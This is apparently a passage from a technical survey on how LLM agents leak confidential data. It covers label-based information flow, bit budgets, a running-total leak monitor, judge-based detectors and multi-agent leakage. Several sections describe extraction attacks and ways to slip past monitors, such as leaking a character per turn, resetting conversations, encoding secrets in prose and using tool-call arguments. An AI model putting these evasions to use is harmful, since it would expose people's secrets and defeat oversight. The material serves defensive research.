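They add the data's form to its security label. A yes-or-no answer drawn from the takeover memo would be labeled ((T, H), bool), and a free-text summary would be labeled ((T, H), string). A policy can then release the first, which is a kind of declassification, and block the second.

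Their worked example concerns untrusted data, not secrets. An assistant must check whether any of three emails asks for a meeting. The answer is a yes or no, and that one bit is very unlikely to carry an attacker's instructions, so a policy can let the assistant act on it. This reasoning applies less well to confidentiality, because one bit can be the whole secret, as in the takeover memo. When the answer is chosen from a fixed list, a longer list also lets it carry more information, up to 1.58 bits for three items and almost 10 for a thousand.

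There is little evidence on how well these typed answers work in practice. Costa and colleagues ran their AgentDojo tests without restricting output forms because most of the tasks didn't need the restriction. One open research direction listed in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) is labels that record how much information an output carries. Such labels might reduce label creep, since an output that barely depends on a secret would no longer need the secret's full label.

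### Why small releases need a running total

A policy that checks each answer separately would approve all four answers that together identify one company out of sixteen. FIDES could in principle catch this, since Costa and colleagues note that a policy can also check the history of a run. But the release rule they describe checks only the label on a single output.

How fast a secret leaks depends on the questions asked. Smith compares guessing a password with searching a sorted list. Four questions of the form "is it this company?" raise the chance of a correct guess from 1/16 to 5/16, while four that each halve the list raise it to 1. Yet the first question of either kind leaks one bit of min-entropy. Adding up the leakage of each question, measured separately, gives a safe upper limit of 4 bits in both cases, but it overstates the leak from the "is it this company?" questions.

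Mutual information adds up exactly, provided that each term counts only what is new:

I(S; O₁, …, O_T) = Σ I(S; O_t | O₁, …, O_{t−1}).

If an assistant gives the same answer twice, the second answer leaks nothing new. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) applies this kind of accounting to conversations and shows that if one turn can carry at most C bits, T turns can carry at most T × C. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) tested a related prediction, that the number of queries an attacker needs is inversely proportional to the bits each query leaks. Query counts on seven language models closely matched this prediction for attacks that included extracting the developer's hidden instructions. When the models also exposed their reasoning or word probabilities, the leak grew by about half a bit per query, which cut the typical number of queries for one kind of attack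 from thousands to tens.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets*, measured how a business secret leaks over a series of requests. Small firms ask cloud models for pricing advice, and some tools disguise the firm's figures before sending them. The observer is the model's provider, who knows the method of disguise and the industry's typical prices, and can link requests from the same account. Because real firms keep their margins private, the study used synthetic firms. With one disguise, which replaces the numbers but keeps their order, the provider could estimate a firm's profit margin to within five percentage points in 25.0 percent of cases after one request and in 59.4 percent after 16.

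In that test, the tool created a new disguise for every request. Each new disguise gives the provider another independent view of the same numbers, and combining the views reduces the error, as averaging repeated measurements does. New disguises therefore helped the provider, even though they seem safer than reusing one. Over the series, its success rose by 29.4 percentage points more with new disguises than with a single reused one, and a test of one request at a time would have missed most of the leak.

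### A monitor for slow leaks

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) presents a monitor that keeps a running total for a whole conversation. The paper considers an attacker who extracts passwords and access keys from an agent's context a little at a time. At one character per turn, the attacker may never trigger a filter that checks each reply separately.

Ideally, the monitor would enforce a budget of B bits:

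Σ I(Y_t; C | Y_{<t}, X_{≤t}) ≤ B.

Here C is the secret part of the context, Y_t is the agent's reply at turn t, Y_{<t} are its earlier replies, and X_{≤t} are the user's messages through turn t. Each term is the new information one reply gives about the secrets, as in the sum above.

Nobody can calculate these terms directly for a large language model, so Chauhan and Revankar estimate them with a method called InfoNCE:

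1. A trained scoring model receives the agent's reply, the conversation so far, the real secrets and 16 decoys.
2. It scores how well the reply fits each of the 17 candidates, and the monitor converts the scores into shares that add up to 1.
3. If the real secrets receive a share p, the estimated leak is log₂(17p) bits.

A reply that gives no clue should leave the real secrets with a share of about 1/17, which gives an estimate of zero bits. A share of one half gives 3.09 bits. The largest possible share is 1, so no turn can score above log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits, even if the agent prints an entire password. For large leaks, Chauhan and Revankar rely on other detectors, including fake credentials planted in the context.

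The monitor adds up the estimates. When the total reaches 90 percent of the budget, it removes the most suspicious parts of a reply, and at 100 percent it blocks the reply.

The monitor was tested on 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns each, with small leaks attempted in four to eight of the turns. With a budget of 10 bits, it detected the attack in 90 percent of the conversations, on average at turn 9, and blocked nothing by mistake. LlamaGuard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, checked each turn separately and detected 12 percent of the attacks. Planted credentials caught 6 percent, and a search for exact pieces of the secrets caught none.

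The comparison supports keeping a total, although Chauhan and Revankar call it preliminary because they wrote the small test set themselves. Every test conversation contained an attack, so the results show little about how often the monitor would interrupt a long, innocent conversation, where small errors could also add up. The attacks the monitor missed came early in conversations that ended before the total reached the limit. An attacker could also start a new conversation to reset the total.

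For agents, the largest gap is that the monitor checks replies but not the arguments of tool calls, so it would never count the calendar booking. Even a perfect monitor with a budget of 10 bits wouldn't protect the takeover memo, because the secret is only one bit and could leak in full without exceeding the budget.

### Why a low estimate cannot certify a limit

InfoNCE gives a lower bound on mutual information, so on average its estimate is no higher than the true leak, but it can be much lower. If the estimates add up to 6 bits and the budget is 10, the true total might be 6 bits, or it might be 60 and exceed the budget.

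One cause is the ceiling of 4.09 bits per turn. Another is that the scoring model can count only the clues it detects. If the agent encodes a password in an unfamiliar way, or hides it in ordinary prose, the scoring model may rate the real secrets no higher than the decoys and record no leak.

A high total is therefore useful evidence that something has leaked, but a low total doesn't show that the agent stayed within its budget. Even a high total doesn't prove a leak in a particular conversation, because the mathematical bound applies to averages. Chauhan and Revankar acknowledge this and call the result a practical signal. They write that certifying a limit would require an estimate that errs on the high side or a separate, verified mechanism for controlling information flow.

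### Budgets that bound a leak from above

The simplest way to avoid underestimating a leak is to count the possible answers, regardless of which one the agent gives. *Trident* (2026) describes an agent system that does this. Its planning model never reads untrusted text, but sends a second model questions with fixed sets of answers. The system deducts bits from a budget before it reveals each answer. A yes-or-no answer uses 1 bit, and a choice among k options uses log₂ k bits. The system also deducts one bit whenever the success or failure of a step might depend on hidden data, since a refusal can reveal information.

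With an answer budget of β bits and a failure budget of σ bits, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) different courses of action for the agent, if the user's input and the models' random choices stay fixed. This theorem, whose proof has been checked in Lean, limits how far an attacker can steer the agent. It does not yet cover secrets, though the paper notes that the design could include confidentiality labels. The same counting would work for secrets. If an observer can see at most 2^B different outcomes, the chance of guessing the secret grows by a factor of at most 2^B. But the count would have to cover everything the observer sees, and *Trident* leaves out the contents of sealed text, such as the body of an email, which a recipient can read.

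Counting answers this way is too cautious, because an answer that everyone expected counts as much as a surprising one. In *MNC*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead score each message between agents by how much it raises the estimated risk that someone could infer the secret. They set one limit for each message and another for the total. When no useful message fits within these limits, the system can pass the job to a trusted intermediary, decline, or ask the user. This approach is more flexible, but the limits are only as reliable as the risk estimate.

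Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Only Disclosure*, prove a limit on how much free text can leak. In their system, a small model on the user's device reads a private document and writes an answer with help from a large cloud model, which sees only the question and the answer so far. At each word, the device measures how far the private document has shifted the choice of word from what the public information alone would suggest. It subtracts that amount from a budget, and once the budget runs out, the document can no longer influence the answer. The total budget bounds the mutual information between the document and everything the cloud provider receives, apart from the timing of messages.

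Smith's warning about averages also applies here. A random six-digit code contains 19.9 bits. Under a budget of 5.8 bits, the provider's chance of guessing the code could be as high as 34 percent. To keep that chance below one in a thousand, the budget would have to be under 0.01 bits. In a test with 48 questions that asked for such a code, budgets of 5.8 and 23 bits both kept it out of every answer, but the 23-bit budget offers no guarantee because it is larger than the code's 19.9 bits.

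The same test shows why a budget must cover more than the final answer. In another design, the device sends draft text to the cloud model for checking. The code never appeared in the answers, but it reached the cloud in rejected drafts in 5 of 48 sessions.

Strict budgets can make the system useless for some tasks. Yuan and colleagues gave it school-level math problems and hid the numbers from the cloud model. The smallest device model solved 41 percent on its own and 83 percent with the cloud's help and no limit, at an average charge of about 104 bits per answer. A budget of 23 bits reduced the score with the cloud's help to 2 percent, the same as the cloud model's score without the numbers. The same budget changed the results little on questions about private documents, where answers were short.

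Budgets also add up across answers, so ten answers with a budget of 5.8 bits each could together leak 58 bits. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a running total for each document, which would also stop an attacker from resetting the total by starting a new conversation. For the math problems, the cloud model could instead write a program without seeing the numbers, and the device ran it privately. This solved 69 percent of the problems and used none of the budget, because it revealed nothing about the numbers to the cloud.

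## Paraphrase, summary and translation

The budget of Yuan and colleagues limits a leak regardless of the words the system picks. Many output filters instead search for particular strings or formats, so they can miss a secret that an agent has restated.

The takeover assistant's summary for the manager would pass this kind of filter because it contains neither the memo's sentences nor the name Halden. Translating the memo into Portuguese would change almost every string but keep the meaning.

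A model can leak a secret by giving a hint that makes it easy to guess. *SoK* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how language models reveal meaning without repeating text, gives the example of a password that contains a date of birth. A model might write that the password's owner likes to combine her birth year with a date in spring, without ever printing the password. A string search for the password would miss this, but someone who knows her birth year would have only about 92 dates left to try.

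### Why rewording does not remove a label

The confidentiality rule in FIDES checks labels rather than wording, so rewording a secret does not bypass the rule. A summary or translation of a confidential memo, or a poem about it, carries the memo's label.

A restated secret leaks when a system checks the wording of a text rather than its confidentiality label. A reviewer may remove the label from a summary because the summary looks harmless. Many agent systems have no labels, so they can only check the text.

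Even where labels exist, label creep gives developers a reason to inspect the wording of outputs instead of relying on the labels. Methods for identifying which input influenced an output could narrow the labels.

### Three ways to look for a leak

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) combines three methods of recognising secrets. Its benchmark has 1,000 invented tasks from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each task comes with a store of confidential fields, typically 29, of which the agent needs about three. An agent that schedules appointments, for instance, needs a patient's name and preferences but not the diagnosis. Any field the agent doesn't need counts as a leak if it appears in a message, even a message to another agent in the same system.

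The methods work as follows:

1. For planted markers, the testers put unique made-up strings among the confidential data. A program then searches the agent's output for those strings. A match shows that the agent copied the text, so there are no false alarms, but an agent that rewords the data leaves the marker out.
2. For structured data, a program searches for known formats, such as the digit groups of a US social security number, card numbers that pass the standard checksum, and diagnosis codes. This works on data that nobody has marked. It can mistake a support ticket numbered TIC-987-65-4321 for a social security number, and it cannot find a diagnosis written as an ordinary sentence.
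3. For meaning, a separate language model, known as the judge, reads a piece of output. It scores how closely the text matches a confidential field in meaning, and the program reports a leak if the score exceeds a threshold.

If V is the set of confidential fields and A is the set that the task needs, a text leaks when

sim(v, text) > 0.72 for some v in V but not in A,

where sim is the similarity in meaning. El Yagoubi and colleagues keep the confidential values out of the judge's prompt to avoid exposing them again, but they do not explain how the judge then compares the text with those values.

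They compared the methods on 1,000 pieces of text:

| Method | Leaks found | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Markers | 8% | 0% |
| Markers and patterns | 18% | 0.2% |
| Judge alone | 92.6% | 6.2% |
| All three | 93.4% | 4.8% |

The gap between patterns and the judge is large because the agents often reworded what they leaked. El Yagoubi and colleagues report that 82 percent of leaks were reworded. The exact share is uncertain, however, because their counts by type add up to only 226 leaks, although more than 3,400 runs of the benchmark leaked something.

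The last two rows of the table are also hard to reconcile. Adding markers and patterns can catch more leaks, but it cannot reduce the judge's false alarms unless they can override its verdicts, and the paper describes no such rule. Elsewhere, the paper gives the judge alone a false-alarm rate of 4.8 percent.

A lower threshold misses fewer leaks but flags more harmless texts. El Yagoubi and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.72 using 200 hand-labeled texts, half of which contained leaks. At that threshold, the judge missed 7.4 percent of the leaks and flagged 4.8 percent of the harmless texts. Lowering it to 0.60 would have cut the misses to 2.8 percent but raised the false alarms to 12.4 percent. At 0.85, the judge would have flagged 1.2 percent of the harmless texts but missed 21.3 percent of the leaks.

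A threshold that suits one judge may not suit another. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, used the same three methods with a different judging model. Two experts labelled a sample of texts that the simpler methods could not settle, and found 32 leaks and 267 harmless texts. With the threshold at 0.72, the judge missed 6 of the 32 leaks. At 0.50 it missed only 2, with no increase in false alarms. The sample is small, but it shows why they set a new threshold instead of reusing the old one.

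### What a judge's errors do to the results

El Yagoubi and colleagues ran their tasks on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and obtained 4,979 usable runs. When two agents shared the work, the judge and the simpler methods found a leak in the final answer in 27.2 percent of runs and in the messages between the agents in 68.8 percent. In 41.7 percent of runs, an auditor who read only the final answer would have missed a leak, because the answer was clean but the agents had leaked data to each other or into shared memory.

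El Yagoubi and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, because the judge misses some leaks. But false alarms push the rates up. If p is the true share of leaks, the reported share should be roughly

0.934p + 0.048(1 − p),

using the error rates for all three methods together. By this formula, the reported 27.2 percent corresponds to a true rate of about 25 percent, and 68.8 percent corresponds to about 72 percent. The calculation is rough because the error rates describe pieces of text, while the results describe whole runs.

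When the measured leak rate is low, false alarms can make up most of it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's final answers were flagged as leaking in 3.3 percent of runs, less than the 4.8 percent that false alarms alone should produce. The error rates from the test set therefore can't apply to those answers, and an unknown part of the 3.3 percent may be false alarms.

An expert reviewed 100 of the detected leaks and confirmed 94. This is good evidence that most of the detected leaks were real, though it can't show how many leaks the judge missed.

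False alarms would matter more in everyday use, where leaks are presumably rarer than in a benchmark. If one message in 100 leaked confidential data, a detector with these error rates would catch about 93 of the 100 leaks in 10,000 messages. It would also flag about 475 harmless messages, or about five false alarms for every leak caught.

Evidence on translated secrets is especially limited. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested only English text and warn that other languages may need a different threshold. A judge that understands both languages should recognise a translated memo more often than a string search would, but the study's error rates don't show how much more often.

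### What exact matching misses

In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the same weakness. They sent prompts designed to extract private data from agents that used stored memories, retrieved documents or tools. They labeled 200 of the outputs by hand, counting as a leak anything that an attacker could use. Exact matching had missed 12 of the 100 leaks they found.

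Twelve percent is far below the 82 percent that markers and patterns missed in AgentLeak, but the two figures measure different things. Many of Huang and colleagues' prompts asked for the exact private text, which encourages copying. In the one missed leak that they print, the agent returned a secret approval phrase word for word, but the matching program missed it because the rest of the confidential record was missing.

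The result shows that exact matching can miss a leak even when an attacker asks for exact words. It doesn't show how often an agent rewords a secret during ordinary work. When Huang and colleagues removed the extraction requests from their prompts, the tool-using agent leaked in fewer than 7 percent of trials with each of five models. But they checked those trials by exact matching, which would have missed a paraphrase.

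### Redaction and rephrasing

If a filter can't reliably recognise a restated secret, a system can instead rewrite the text before sending it. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on prompts that users send to a cloud model, so its results concern what the model's provider can read, not an agent's replies. One technique replaces names, addresses and similar details with placeholders. Another uses a small model on the user's machine to rephrase the prompt without identifying details.

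The hardest test prompts identified people by their circumstances, such as a finance chief whose wife works for a competitor. Across 200 such prompts, combining placeholders with rephrasing left only 16 percent of the identifying phrases intact word for word, which looks like a success when measured by string search.

Agyemang and colleagues then used a model to judge whether the rewritten text of 20 prompts still identified the same person or organisation. The model judged that it did for 19 of the 20 prompts with placeholders, and for all 20 once they had also been rephrased. They conclude that such techniques can't remove meaning without making the text useless. Users are often asking about the relationships between the people, so a rephrasing that keeps the question also keeps those relationships.

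The argument is plausible, but the test offers only weak support for it. The judge, a small model with 3 billion parameters, also answered yes for only 19 of the 20 original prompts. Since the originals identify their subjects by design, it made at least one mistake. The reported results include no texts for which the right answer was no, so a judge that almost always answered yes would have produced the same results.

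The judge was also given a description of the identifying details, so it could match "a senior executive whose spouse works at a competitor" to the original without being able to name anyone. That phrase might identify the executive to a colleague but not to a stranger at the cloud provider.

### Models that edit their own answers

*Beyond Refusal* (Suleymanov, Rajabov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find and repair sensitive content in their own answers. The models were asked questions from fact-checking sources that could lead them to disclose sensitive facts about a person's identity, damage someone's reputation or repeat dangerous misinformation. Any of these counted as a leak, even though the models had not been given a confidential document.

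The editing procedure has four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer under instructions to avoid sensitive content.
2. An evaluator, which is also a language model, marks the passages that still contain such content and explains the problem.
3. An editor, another language model, rewrites those passages.
4. The evaluator checks the new draft, and the cycle repeats until it finds nothing or the system reaches a fixed number of rounds.

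Averaged over 13 models, the share of answers with a leak fell from 0.78 to 0.51. Most of the improvement came from the instructions in the first step, which reduced the share to 0.55 without any editing. The full procedure lowered the average usefulness score by 9.8 percent and needed two to four times as much computation.

Stronger models were better at editing sensitive information out of their answers. GPT-5 tended to replace sensitive passages with fuller explanations, and its edited answers were longer than the originals. Llama 3.3 70B mostly deleted text, cutting its average answer from 1,479 characters to 394. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, still leaked sensitive information in 90 percent of its answers.

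Suleymanov and colleagues also tested two safety classifiers, one of them a version of LlamaGuard. The classifiers scored 0.01 and 0.17 on F1, a measure that combines missed leaks and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. These scores show that general safety classifiers hardly recognise this kind of content. The test contained no specific secret, so the scores are little evidence of how well a classifier would do if it were told which secret to protect.

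GPT-5 judged all the answers, including its own. On a sample of GPT-5's answers, people agreed with its full verdict 77 percent of the time before editing and 91 percent afterwards. Agreement was lower on the unedited answers, which are the baseline for measuring the improvement.

### Messages between agents

In a system with several agents, each message is another chance to restate a secret. For example, a user may give a salary figure to an agent that is authorized to receive it. That agent may then include the figure in a request for help to a second agent that is not. This can happen without an attacker or a faulty program.

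Ogundoyin and Ikram studied this with 485 of the AgentLeak tasks. They ran each task with two agents and then with groups of four to ten, arranged in different ways. They counted a leak only when a protected value reached a recipient that wasn't permitted to have it, and they recorded separately whether it reached one of the agents added to form the larger group.

The size and arrangement of the group hardly changed how often something leaked, which stayed between 60.6 and 62.8 percent of tasks. But in a hierarchy of seven agents, at least one agent added to the original pair received a protected value in 52.2 percent of tasks, the highest share for any group tested. This shows that adding agents mainly increases how many agents receive the same confidential information.

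The software that connects the agents also affects how much distance matters. In the AutoGen framework, agents pass information by writing messages to each other. In the seven-agent hierarchy, a secret reached an added agent in 34.0 percent of runs when at least one added agent was a single step from the agent that first held the secret, and in 2.8 percent when all of them were further away. Distance made little difference in another framework, LangGraph, where agents keep information in a shared state.

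Restated details are often wrong. Ogundoyin and Ikram checked values with one correct form, such as phone numbers and dates of birth, and found that 26 percent were accurate in LangGraph and 87 percent in AutoGen. A leak rate that counts every apparent disclosure can therefore overstate what a reader learns.

Facts that agents express in ordinary prose may spread more easily than identifiers. In Ogundoyin and Ikram's tests with Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, structured details such as account numbers reached added agents in at most 3.7 percent of cases, compared with 27.6 percent for confidential strategies and 63.6 percent for criminal histories. Ogundoyin and Ikram don't treat this as a general property of models, but it is a concern for a secret like the takeover memo, which has no fixed format that a filter could detect.

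One defence is to remove protected values from the messages. El Yagoubi and colleagues tried this on 120 tasks, deleting every confidential field that the task did not require. Internal leaks fell from 31.5 to 2.4 percent. Task completion also fell, from 78.6 to 73.9 percent, mostly because some agents needed information that the filter had deleted.

Ogundoyin and Ikram built a more selective filter, RECONS, which looks for protected values, checks whether the recipient is allowed to have them, and changes or removes only those that aren't allowed. Without a filter, 96.7 percent of the unauthorised disclosures in their test got through. RECONS reduced this to 29.25 percent, about the same as deleting every detected value, but preserved 94.1 percent of the permitted disclosures, compared with 20.5 percent under deletion.

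Detection failures caused 95.5 percent of the disclosures that RECONS let through. A confidentiality label does not depend on detection, so it would not have failed in this way. Ogundoyin and Ikram gave up the formal guarantees of a system like FIDES so that their filter could work on agents whose internal data flows are hidden from it.

### How general a summary must be

The five studies define a leak differently, so their percentages can't be compared directly. The assistant's sentence to the manager about joining forces with an established rival would count as a leak under some of these definitions but not others.

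| Study | What counts as a leak | The sentence about a rival |
|---|---|---|
| El Yagoubi and colleagues | Any confidential field that the task does not need | A leak, if the summary doesn't need the deal |
| Ogundoyin and Ikram | A protected value that reaches someone not permitted to have it | A leak, because the manager is outside the deal |
| Huang and colleagues | Private content that an attacker could use | Probably a leak, since an investor could trade on it |
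| Agyemang and colleagues | Text that still identifies the same person or organisation | A leak only if the reader can tell that the rival is Halden |
| Suleymanov and colleagues | Sensitive identity details, harm to reputation or misinformation | Probably not a leak |

Even within one definition, it is hard to say how vague a statement must be before it stops disclosing anything. El Yagoubi and colleagues count "Patient is being treated for diabetes" as a leak of a diagnosis code, and "Account balance exceeds $50,000" as a leak of the precise balance. If a reader thought every whole-dollar balance up to $100,000 was equally likely, the second statement would reveal only one of the about 16.6 bits needed to identify the exact balance, but a lender who only wanted to know whether the customer had more than $50,000 would learn all they needed.

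The assistant could instead write that the firm expects to grow, which is closer to what any company might announce. A judge would score this as less similar to the memo. But what the manager learns depends on what the assistant would have written without the deal. If it would have written the same sentence, the manager learns nothing. If it would have predicted a steady year, a manager who knows how it usually writes can infer the deal, even though the sentence resembles nothing in the memo.

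Similarity in meaning is an imperfect measure of disclosure. A check that relies on it may pass a vague sentence that reveals the whole secret, or flag one that closely matches a confidential memo but repeats only what newspapers have already reported. Such checks also usually examine one text at a time, so they can miss confidential information that a reader could infer from several texts that are harmless separately.

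A firm can avoid the problem for some summaries, such as the manager's, by keeping the memo out of the conversation where the assistant writes them. This doesn't work when the summary has to reflect the secret, as when the finance director wants to tell staff something about the coming year without announcing the deal. Someone who knows both the memo and the audience then has to decide how much to release.

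People won't always agree on that decision. To define what each AgentLeak task required, two specialists in the relevant field rated every confidential item. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, ranged from 0.75 for corporate tasks to 0.82 for healthcare. They judged only whether a task needed a whole item, such as a diagnosis or a salary, not how vague an agent's description of it should be to be safe.

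## Combination, omission and refusal

The specialists who rated the AgentLeak tasks considered one item at a time. But a task can need several items that together imply something none of them reveals alone. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, uses "composition" for a disclosure that appears only when someone combines two or more responses, and "inference" for what an adversary can deduce from a single response. An agent can also combine several records itself and state what they imply.

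### A conclusion that no record contains

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines this risk by three conditions. Let I be the user's request, o₁ to o_N the results from the agent's tools, and S a conclusion the task does not require. The symbol ⊢ means "supports with high confidence".

1. S is sensitive.
2. No single result supports it: (I, {oᵢ}) ⊬ S for every i.
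3. Some set M of at least two results does: (I, M) ⊢ S.

Suppose the takeover firm's assistant has never read the memo. A manager outside the deal asks what head office spent on travel and outside advice in March. The assistant opens three records: train tickets to the town where Halden is based, a bill from a law firm that specialises in takeovers, and a bank's fee for valuing a manufacturer. Each record on its own has plausible innocent explanations. The assistant gives the total and adds that the money was spent preparing to buy Halden.

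A hypothetical example shows how the conditions work together. Suppose a well-informed outsider puts the chance of a deal at 1 percent, and each record is ten times as likely to exist if there is a deal as if there isn't. If the records are otherwise independent, the chance rises to 9 percent after one record, 50 percent after two and 91 percent after three. The second condition therefore allows a single record to reveal something, as long as it reveals too little to support the conclusion.

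### How often agents state the conclusion

Qiao and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,000 synthetic tasks. For each task, they started with a sensitive conclusion based on privacy laws and policies, split it into two to five fragments, and put each fragment in a tool result that also held something the task required. They then wrote a harmless request that needed all of those results, so an agent could not avoid the fragments by opening fewer records. None of the tasks involved an attacker.

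In the test, a model read the request and the descriptions of six tools, chose which to use, and wrote an answer from their stored results. One judge model decided whether the answer completed the task and whether it stated or clearly implied the sensitive conclusion, and a second reviewed its decisions. People who rechecked 30 percent of the benchmark agreed with 90.3 percent of the judgments.

The six models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-Flash, completed 98.0 percent of the tasks on average and leaked the conclusion in 88.6 percent. The best of them, GPT-5.4, still leaked in 86.4 percent. Leakage rose from 78.7 percent when the conclusion depended on two results to 93.4 percent when it depended on five. Two of the models leaked about as often when they repeated the tasks without the irrelevant tools, and when they repeated them with results arriving one at a time.

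These figures don't estimate how often agents leak in practice, because every task contained a trap. The definition of a leak is also broad, since the judge saw only the conclusion and the answer. A reply could therefore count as a leak even if its only reader was the person it described. Some of the conclusions are not obviously sensitive. In a task that Qiao and colleagues print in full, the conclusion is that a person has "packet addressing signals in a network communication trace". One result contains a coded marker and the other explains the code, and Qwen3-32B leaked by mentioning the explanation in a routing note. GPT-5.4 completed the same task without mentioning it, which shows that the disclosure was unnecessary.

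Qiao and colleagues tried three remedies: letting models reason in writing before answering, adding privacy instructions, and retraining one model. The table gives the instruction that reduced leakage most in each setting.

| Setting | Tasks completed | Conclusion leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Four models, no written reasoning | 97.8% | 89.4% |
| The same, told to follow privacy law and policy | 98.7% | 86.7% |
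| Four models, with written reasoning | 97.9% | 81.4% |
| The same, told to include only what the task needs | 94.2% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B on 500 separate tasks | 98.8% | 78.4% |
| The same, told to consider the recipient and purpose | 97.8% | 74.0% |
| The same, after retraining instead | 97.4% | 64.8% |

The retraining used examples of safe, complete answers and then pairs of better and worse ones. It worked better than instructions on the same tasks, but the model still leaked in almost two-thirds of them. Written reasoning can also leak. In 11 percent of the runs with reasoning, the conclusion appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, where an auditor would normally look.

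### Questions spread across several agents

The reader can also combine the information. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) studies an attacker who questions several agents in turn, each of which holds one table of data. In the paper's example, one agent knows which customer number belongs to John, another knows that this customer bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and a third knows that John has no diagnosed heart condition. Together, the answers suggest that he is privately worried about his heart.

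They ran 119 scenarios with harmful and harmless versions of such questions. The attacker received a correct plan in advance, so the results approximate a worst case. When agents running on Qwen3-32B only reasoned step by step, the attacker failed in 31.1 percent of the harmful cases, but the same share of harmless requests also failed, which suggests that the agents weren't distinguishing between them. Gemini-2.5-pro showed the same pattern, with 34.1 percent of each failing. GPT-5 did better, stopping 70.5 percent of the harmful attempts, while 36.4 percent of the harmless requests failed.

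In one defence, each agent estimates what the questioner already knows and might be trying to find out. With Gemini-2.5-pro, this stopped 96.6 percent of harmful attempts, but the success rate for harmless requests fell from 65.9 to 52.9 percent. In another defence, the agents pool their histories of questions and answers, and any agent can veto a reply. This stopped 89.9 percent of harmful attempts and let 69.7 percent of harmless requests succeed. The pooled history serves the same purpose as a running total of leaked bits.

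### Why labels on single records miss combinations

Suppose the manager may read each of the three spending records, so each has the label L. The label on anything the assistant derives from them is then

L ⊔ L ⊔ L = L,

and the assistant may tell the manager about Halden. The join is never stricter than its inputs require, so it cannot register that three permitted records support a forbidden conclusion. An administrator could label all three records H, but the manager could then no longer learn the total spending, which comes from the same records.

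Ordinary label tracking stops the disclosure if the manager is not allowed to read at least one of the records. It fails when someone has cleared each record separately without considering what the records imply together.

It is debatable whether telling the manager is a leak in that case. The assistant's answer depends only on data the manager may read, so it satisfies noninterference. *Agents That Know Too Much* argues that a disclosure can violate privacy without leaking anything in the information-theoretic sense, for instance when accurate data goes to the wrong person or is used for the wrong purpose. That view fits the takeover better. The manager would probably never have opened the three records side by side, but the assistant did so unprompted. Still, even without an agent, a firm that gives people access to all the pieces is relying on nobody putting them together.

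To forbid the disclosure, the policy has to label the conclusion itself. It could state that nobody outside the deal may learn of a plan to buy Halden, and give the label H to any combination of records that supports the conclusion that such a plan exists. Patil and colleagues tested a version of this approach by giving agents a list of sensitive combinations and a history of past questions. GPT-5 then stopped 92.1 percent of harmful attempts, up from 70.5 percent, with almost no change in how it handled harmless requests. Gemini-2.5-pro stopped only 39.1 percent and Qwen3-32B 29.8 percent. The effectiveness of a policy about conclusions therefore depends on the model that applies it, unless software can work out what the records imply.

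In a database, it is sometimes possible to work out what else must be hidden to protect a secret value. *Preventing Inferences through Data Dependencies on Sensitive Data* (2022) deals with tables in which some values determine others. If everyone on the same pay grade earns the same salary, an employee's hidden salary can be worked out from her grade and the salary of a colleague on that grade. The system therefore hides further cells, as few as possible, until an observer cannot rule out any value for the secret one. This method requires the rules linking the values to be written down, and nobody has a complete list of what a language model might infer from a document such as a lawyer's bill.

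### What an agent leaves in place

An agent can also confirm a secret without writing anything about it. Suppose an outsider has a list of statements about the firm, some true and some invented. If an agent that knows the facts corrects the list by deleting only the false entries, the outsider learns that the rest are true. If each of ten entries was equally likely to be true or false, the agent's choices reveal ten bits of information.

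*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of leak in 105 simulated scenarios, each run three times. The agents followed one of three sets of privacy instructions that an automated search had developed to counter deceptive requests for information.

| Privacy instructions | Items leaked to deceptive requests | Items leaked by omission |
|---|---|---|
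| Verify consent | 3.4% | 54.7% |
| Follow a two-stage procedure with an identity check | 1.9% | 75.6% |
| The same procedure after another round of improvement | 1.2% | 69.7% |

The more elaborate instructions worked better against the requests they were designed for but worse against omission. The agent starts their checks when it recognises a request for information, and correcting a list looks like routine work. A filter on outgoing text is also weak against omission, because a deletion contains no text to inspect. Shim and colleagues instead propose a release gate that compares each proposed change with the protected records.

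They also tested an agent on real Gmail and Notion accounts with a defence called PrivacyChecker, which uses a language model to judge whether each flow of information is appropriate. The agent leaked 34.7 percent of the items. This figure is harder to interpret because they counted a leak whenever a sensitive fact appeared word for word in something the agent wrote to the shared page. An agent that copied out the whole list, with both true and false entries, would count as leaking even though the outsider couldn't tell from the list which entries were true.

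### When a refusal gives the answer

Some refusals quote the value they decline to reveal. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports 895 trials in which a model had a protected value in its context and a user tried to extract it. The value appeared in 52 of the final answers, and 27 of those were refusals. Even a string search could catch these explicit flows.

A refusal that quotes nothing can be just as revealing. Suppose an employee asks the takeover assistant whether the firm is buying each of three competitors. The assistant answers no for the first two but says it can't discuss the third, Halden. If the memo had ruled out buying Halden, the assistant would have answered no again. The memo's contents determined whether the assistant refused, so the refusal is an implicit flow, even though its wording is generic.

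*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) reports a test of three models that were protecting secrets. When a request contained part of a secret, one model refused 40 percent of the time and another 50 percent, although their instructions told them not to confirm or deny guesses. Neither refused any of the requests that didn't contain part of a secret. These rates are rough because there were only 20 trials of each kind.

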